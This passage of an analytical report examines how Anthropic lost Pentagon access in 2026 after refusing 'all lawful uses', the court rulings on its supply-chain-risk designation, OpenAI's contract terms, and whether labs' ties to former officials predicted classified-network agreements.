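| Google | Missing | Level 1; prototype agreement | Level 1; agreement for level 3, actual use missing |
| xAI (part of SpaceX from February) | Elon Musk's earlier government role; otherwise missing | Prototype agreement | Levels 1 and 3 |
| Meta | Andrew Bosworth's Army commission, Dina Powell McCormick; otherwise missing | Open Llama models available to agencies; actual use missing | Not in the May announcement; actual use missing |
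| Reflection AI | Missing | None known | Agreement for level 3; actual use missing |

### How Anthropic lost its access

In its March 2026 complaint, Anthropic described Claude as reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed history. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used the Claude Gov models through partners' platforms. Anthropic's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see the Pentagon's prompts.

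The dispute began in autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

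The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits on practical grounds as well as on principle. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official argued that the two prohibitions had large gray areas, and that it was unworkable to negotiate individual uses with a supplier or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one. Michael later declared in court that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the Pentagon refusing to let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Amodei (2026) replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the exceptions covered broad areas of use and that operational decisions belonged to the military.

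On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If he refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of sensitive government systems. Hegseth also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile because they implied that Anthropic was both dangerous and essential.

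Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and made the formal determination on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letter that evening.

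Removing Claude took longer than the orders allowed. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported in March that some military users were delaying the removal and that others expected the Pentagon and Anthropic to settle. Scientific American explained that technicians had to remove each integration separately and that any replacement needed its own security approvals. The Pentagon confirmed in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to a BBC report cited in 吳's *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (2026). The BBC's sources said Claude had remained in use until early that month, including in operations against Iran. The court order cites news reports that the NSA began deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April, after the ban.

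### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, and courts reached opposite results on them. The older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on the designation made under this law. The judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticizing it, and that the record contained no sign that Anthropic could tamper with a model already in use. A deployed copy of Claude does not change, Anthropic cannot shut it down, and the Pentagon and cloud providers test each new version before approving it. The government conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than other AI models, whose workings are also a "black box", and relied instead on its distrust of the company.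 The judge added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review a designation under it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the court's 2-1 ruling of September 25, which upheld Anthropic's designation. The majority read the law to cover manipulation of a product by "any person", whatever the motive. Anthropic said it had no remote off switch, but the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. The majority also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its views on regulation.

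Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority's concern about future versions is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but OpenAI and Google also train new versions that nobody fully understands. These arguments may legally justify the designation, but they cannot explain why the Pentagon excluded one lab and signed agreements with the others.

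On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. A victory would lift the label but would not require the Pentagon to buy Claude again.

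### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline, and described it publicly the next day. OpenAI says it has three red lines, which bar the Pentagon from using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

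The published contract language on weapons is narrower than the red line. It permits all lawful purposes and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". In a letter to Hegseth on July 6, Warren (2026) pointed out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. If Pentagon policy allowed a particular weapon to fire without human approval, the clause would apparently not forbid OpenAI's model from directing it. OpenAI answers that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, and that it serves its models only from the cloud. That is an obstacle for a missile that may lose its connection, but less of one for a system that stays online or for software that picks targets at a headquarters.

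The wording on surveillance is stronger, partly because OpenAI changed it. The first version ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On March 2, after employees and customers objected, OpenAI announced an added term that bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance with commercially purchased personal data. The word "intentionally" still leaves room for information about Americans that an agency collects while watching someone else, and Warren asked Hegseth whether the agreements allow this. OpenAI also says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws as they stood when it signed, so the government could not widen the permitted uses by relaxing those laws later.

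OpenAI therefore got close to what Anthropic wanted on surveillance, but considerably less on weapons. By its own account, it also kept more technical control than Anthropic had, because it can run and update filters while the Pentagon uses the model. If the Pentagon had mainly feared that a supplier would interfere during an operation, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more than Anthropic's. This makes it more likely that the Pentagon cared about the "all lawful purposes" clause, or about which company was asking for exceptions. However, the public has seen only OpenAI's excerpts, and the full contract may protect the Pentagon from such interference.

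### The announcement of May 1

The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies that will deploy AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". They are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The first version listed seven, and the Pentagon added Oracle later the same day (Breaking Defense, 2026). The department calls all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies", although Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle mainly supply cloud computing and Nvidia mainly makes chips.

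An agreement with the Pentagon is weaker evidence of access than a model already in use there. OpenAI and SpaceX had already deployed their tools in the department, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026). Michael told Vincent that by September military users had ChatGPT and Grok in Maven, Palantir's intelligence and targeting system, which had previously relied on Claude. Reflection had no public model when it got its agreement. In her letter to Hegseth, Warren asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection and whether any official had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives. The letter contains no evidence that any official had.

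The release does not explain Meta's absence. Meta may not have sought an agreement, since agencies could already use its Llama models.

### Did labs with ties do better?

The missing entries in the table prevent a proper comparison, but filling them in could not make ties more common among labs with agreements than among labs without them. Here, a lab has ties if the table lists any, and has an agreement if the May announcement included one. Anthropic and Meta had no agreement, and both had ties. Of the four labs with agreements, OpenAI and xAI had ties, and Google and Reflection may or may not have had them, so the share with ties is between half and all.

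The likelihood ratio is therefore between 0.5 and 1, whatever the missing entries would show, so in these six cases knowing that a lab had ties could not have raised the odds of an agreement.

This result could easily change with more cases, because it depends on only two labs without agreements. Warren asked whether the Pentagon had also negotiated with other companies without reaching a deal. If there were three such companies and none had ties, only 2 of the 5 companies without agreements would have ties. The ratio would then be between 1.25 and 2.5, which would make ties weak evidence for access. A yes-or-no count also treats one reservist at Meta as equal to OpenAI's whole national security team.

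The hires' politics do not predict which labs got Pentagon access either. Chhabra's service under Biden might have hurt Anthropic with the Trump administration, but OpenAI got its agreement even though Mulligan and Baker had also served under Biden.

### Contract terms and politics

Contract terms fit the outcomes better than personnel ties do. Anthropic refused to allow all lawful uses and lost its access, while the eight companies in the May announcement agreed to lawful operational use. Part of this fit is automatic, though, because Hegseth had ordered the lawful-use clause into every AI contract, so no company could have signed one without accepting it.

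The timing at Anthropic is better evidence. Before the dispute, the company had passed an 18-month vetting process for a top secret facility clearance, won its 2025 Pentagon agreement, and heard only praise from government customers for Claude's performance. It lost its Pentagon access within a week of refusing the clause. Its staff still had their clearances and its former officials remained in their posts, so a change in personnel ties cannot explain the loss.

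Political relations explain part of what happened next. If the Pentagon had only wanted different terms, it could have let the contract end, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Instead, the President called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and banned it across the government, including at agencies that had no dispute with it. One person familiar with the talks told Axios that senior defense officials had long been frustrated with the company and welcomed a public fight (*Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026). In a leaked message, Amodei told his staff that the company was out of favor partly because it had not supported Trump. He later apologized for the message's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

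The two courts disagreed in the same way. The appeals court attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, and the California court attributed the government's actions to the company's criticism. Both could be partly right. The refusal was probably enough to cost Anthropic its Pentagon business, and hostility toward the company probably explains why the government went so much further. Warren also cites a report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections, which suggests that the Pentagon still wanted Claude, but on the Pentagon's terms.

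### Did former officials open doors?

Anthropic's best-known former officials probably do not explain its early access, because government agencies were already using Claude in 2024. Chhabra and Fontaine joined in 2025, and the advisory council began that August. Anthropic's partnership with Palantir and Amazon, which already had the necessary networks and customers, is a likelier explanation. Less prominent employees with government experience may have helped earlier. The later appointees may have helped the company win its 2025 agreement or kept the talks going longer, even if they could not preserve its access.

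When Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon was in danger, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, handled it himself. The emails in the court record are between Amodei and Michael, and Sarah Heck, the head of policy, joined Amodei at the meeting with Hegseth. Chris Liddell, a former Trump aide, joined the board in February, the month the talks collapsed, so he had very little time to improve Anthropic's standing with the administration.

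The argument is stronger for OpenAI because Larson, by Burke's account, directed the work on its classified agreement, and the company closed the deal on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. A negotiator who knew the department's offices and contract language could plausibly have saved days or weeks. Mulligan's part is less clear. The Information reported that she, chief executive Sam Altman and the researcher Boaz Barak explained the agreement to worried employees, but that doesn't show she helped negotiate it.

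But the Pentagon was in a hurry, and OpenAI was not the only lab to move quickly. Warren's letter cites a February 23 report that xAI had reached a deal to put Grok on classified systems. xAI therefore reached its deal several days before OpenAI, and did so without Larson. OpenAI also says it held back from classified work until it thought its safeguards were ready, so it need not have lacked contacts before then. To measure Larson's effect, one would want to know when each lab's talks began and how many drafts they went through. Moving quickly also had a drawback for OpenAI, which had to announce new surveillance terms within three days.

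### Resignations and the employees' brief

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March 2026 over the Pentagon agreement, objecting that the company had not deliberated enough about domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A resignation deserves more weight than a critical post online because the person gives up a well-paid job and may know things that outsiders do not. Kalinowski's departure was good evidence that a senior employee thought the limits inadequate, but it added almost nothing to what the public knew about access because OpenAI had already announced the agreement. If several researchers had left without explanation in January, before any announcement, their departures could have been a useful warning.

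Employees of OpenAI and Google also took Anthropic's side in court, filing a brief in their personal capacities on March 13, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. OpenAI kept its agreement, and Google appeared in the Pentagon's announcement seven weeks later. The 2018 protests at Google over Project Maven had achieved much more. Open dissent in 2026 indicated that employees believed military access was growing, but it was a poor predictor of whether their companies would limit it.

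Former officials also supported Anthropic. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief for the company in March, as did a group of former national security officials. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, joined others in urging the full court to rehear the case. Dean Ball, Trump's former AI adviser, signed another brief for Anthropic a few months before OpenAI hired him. People who have spent their careers in national security evidently do not all want what the Pentagon's current leaders want, so a former general at a lab may not press for the Pentagon's terms.

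### How far the comparison reaches

Six labs in one year are too few to show how much personnel ties matter in general. The cases are also not independent, because the same few officials, especially Hegseth and Michael, shaped all the outcomes. A different Secretary might have accepted Anthropic's two exceptions, as the Pentagon had done until autumn 2025, and Anthropic would then look like a lab whose ties and access grew together. Ties might also matter more in an administration that relied less on public ultimatums.

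The evidence on ties is also uneven. Journalists and campaign groups have studied OpenAI and Anthropic closely, but Reflection's staff have attracted little attention. The table would not show informal ties, such as a junior employee's friendship with a relevant official or an investor's introduction.

The Pentagon can also get a lab's models through other companies. It used Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners, so a search for direct contracts alone could have missed most of that use. Microsoft could supply OpenAI's models under its own agreement, and a contractor could build a military product on Llama without telling Meta. Access can also end without the lab's consent, as when the designation forced contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. In these cases the contractor's personnel ties may matter more than the lab's, and a list of former officials at the lab would miss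 the contractor's ties.
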